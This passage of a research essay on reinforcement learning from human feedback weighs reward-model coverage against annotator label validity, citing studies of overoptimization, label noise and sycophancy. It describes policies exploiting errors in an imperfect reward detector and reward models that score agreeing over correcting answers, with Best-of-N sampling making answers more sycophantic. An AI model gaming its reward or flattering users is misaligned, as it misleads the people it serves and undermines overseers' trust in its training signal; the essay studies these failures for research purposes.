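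The correction needs a detector for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues caution that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors. They did not test the correction in training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a rubric of named qualities. Raising the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced how much a text's ratings differed depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Some difference remained, partly because sycophancy was graded imprecisely.

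### The case for putting coverage first

Coverage failures are visible during training. Policies collapse while the learned reward is still rising, and the reward model for Meta's characters went out of date within a month. Overoptimization doesn't require bad annotators, since Gao and colleagues observed it with noiseless labels from a single scorer. They expect the shift away from the training data to cause most of the decline.

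Their fitted curve also suggests how much new data could help. If each of $k$ rounds moves the policy an equal distance, the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward at total distance $d$ rises by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

When $\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 3, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one round, measured at the distance where a single round peaks. This is probably too optimistic, since gains levelled off after about three rounds in simulations by Wolf and colleagues. Still, the effect is large and has a known remedy.

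*AlpacaFarm* (2023) complicates the argument because random label noise caused most of the overoptimization in its simulation of human annotators. The lowest tested error rate that produced overoptimization was 25%. Limited coverage and label noise probably combine to cause it, but more labels would reduce only the random noise, not a bias that annotators share.

### The case for putting labels first

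Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers must establish whether labels reflect preferences before asking how to combine them. The main reason to work in this order is that errors in the labels carry over into later stages. A reward model that has learned a bias shared by the annotators will predict held-out labels well, and it will also match new labels from the same people. The usual checks don't help much either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists agreement between annotators as one way to validate labels, but annotators with the same bias agree with each other. Repeating questions can also fail, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently while judging the wrong quality.

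Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted reward and an exact optimum, yet annotators' bias towards agreement still passes into the reward and grows during training. To measure how often rewards favor agreement, they took prompts that stated a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. This is good evidence that the reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. It is weaker evidence that annotators prefer agreement, because a reward model might also score agreeing answers higher when it fails to recognize the correct answer.

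The size of the loss from bad labels is clearer outside preference learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training a mathematics model on incorrect answers gave 8.5% to 10% lower accuracy than training on clean data, and did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format. For preferences, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public datasets range from very low to nearly 50%, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Without a correct answer, though, a minority preference can be counted as an error. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Nobody has shown that filtering annotators by consistency improves a trained policy.

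Later stages can detect a bad label unless they rely on the same labels. Ivison and colleagues noticed the damage from Chatbot Arena votes because they had a separate safety benchmark. A developer who had tested only with more Arena votes might have seen an improvement.

### Where both could be right

The two rankings measure losses against different targets. Coverage may well be the largest reason a policy falls short of what its annotators prefer, while label validity determines how far those preferences are from what the developer wanted to learn. If a population prefers flattery, all seven assumptions and a theorem guaranteeing recovery of its preferences can hold exactly, and the project can still fail because the resulting policy flatters users.

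The problems also interact. A small bias in the labels does little until optimization exploits it, and better coverage lets the reward model learn that bias more precisely. Labels should therefore account for a larger share of the remaining error as developers collect fresher data. Coverage probably matters more when the choice is between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, while labels probably matter more for contested judgments about harm, politics or emotional support.

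A single experiment could measure the harm from both broken assumptions. It would train four policies on the same number of comparisons, one for each combination of labels (ordinary or checked for a known bias) and rounds of responses (one or several). People who had supplied none of the labels would then judge the results by their own preferences and against facts that the annotators might have got wrong.
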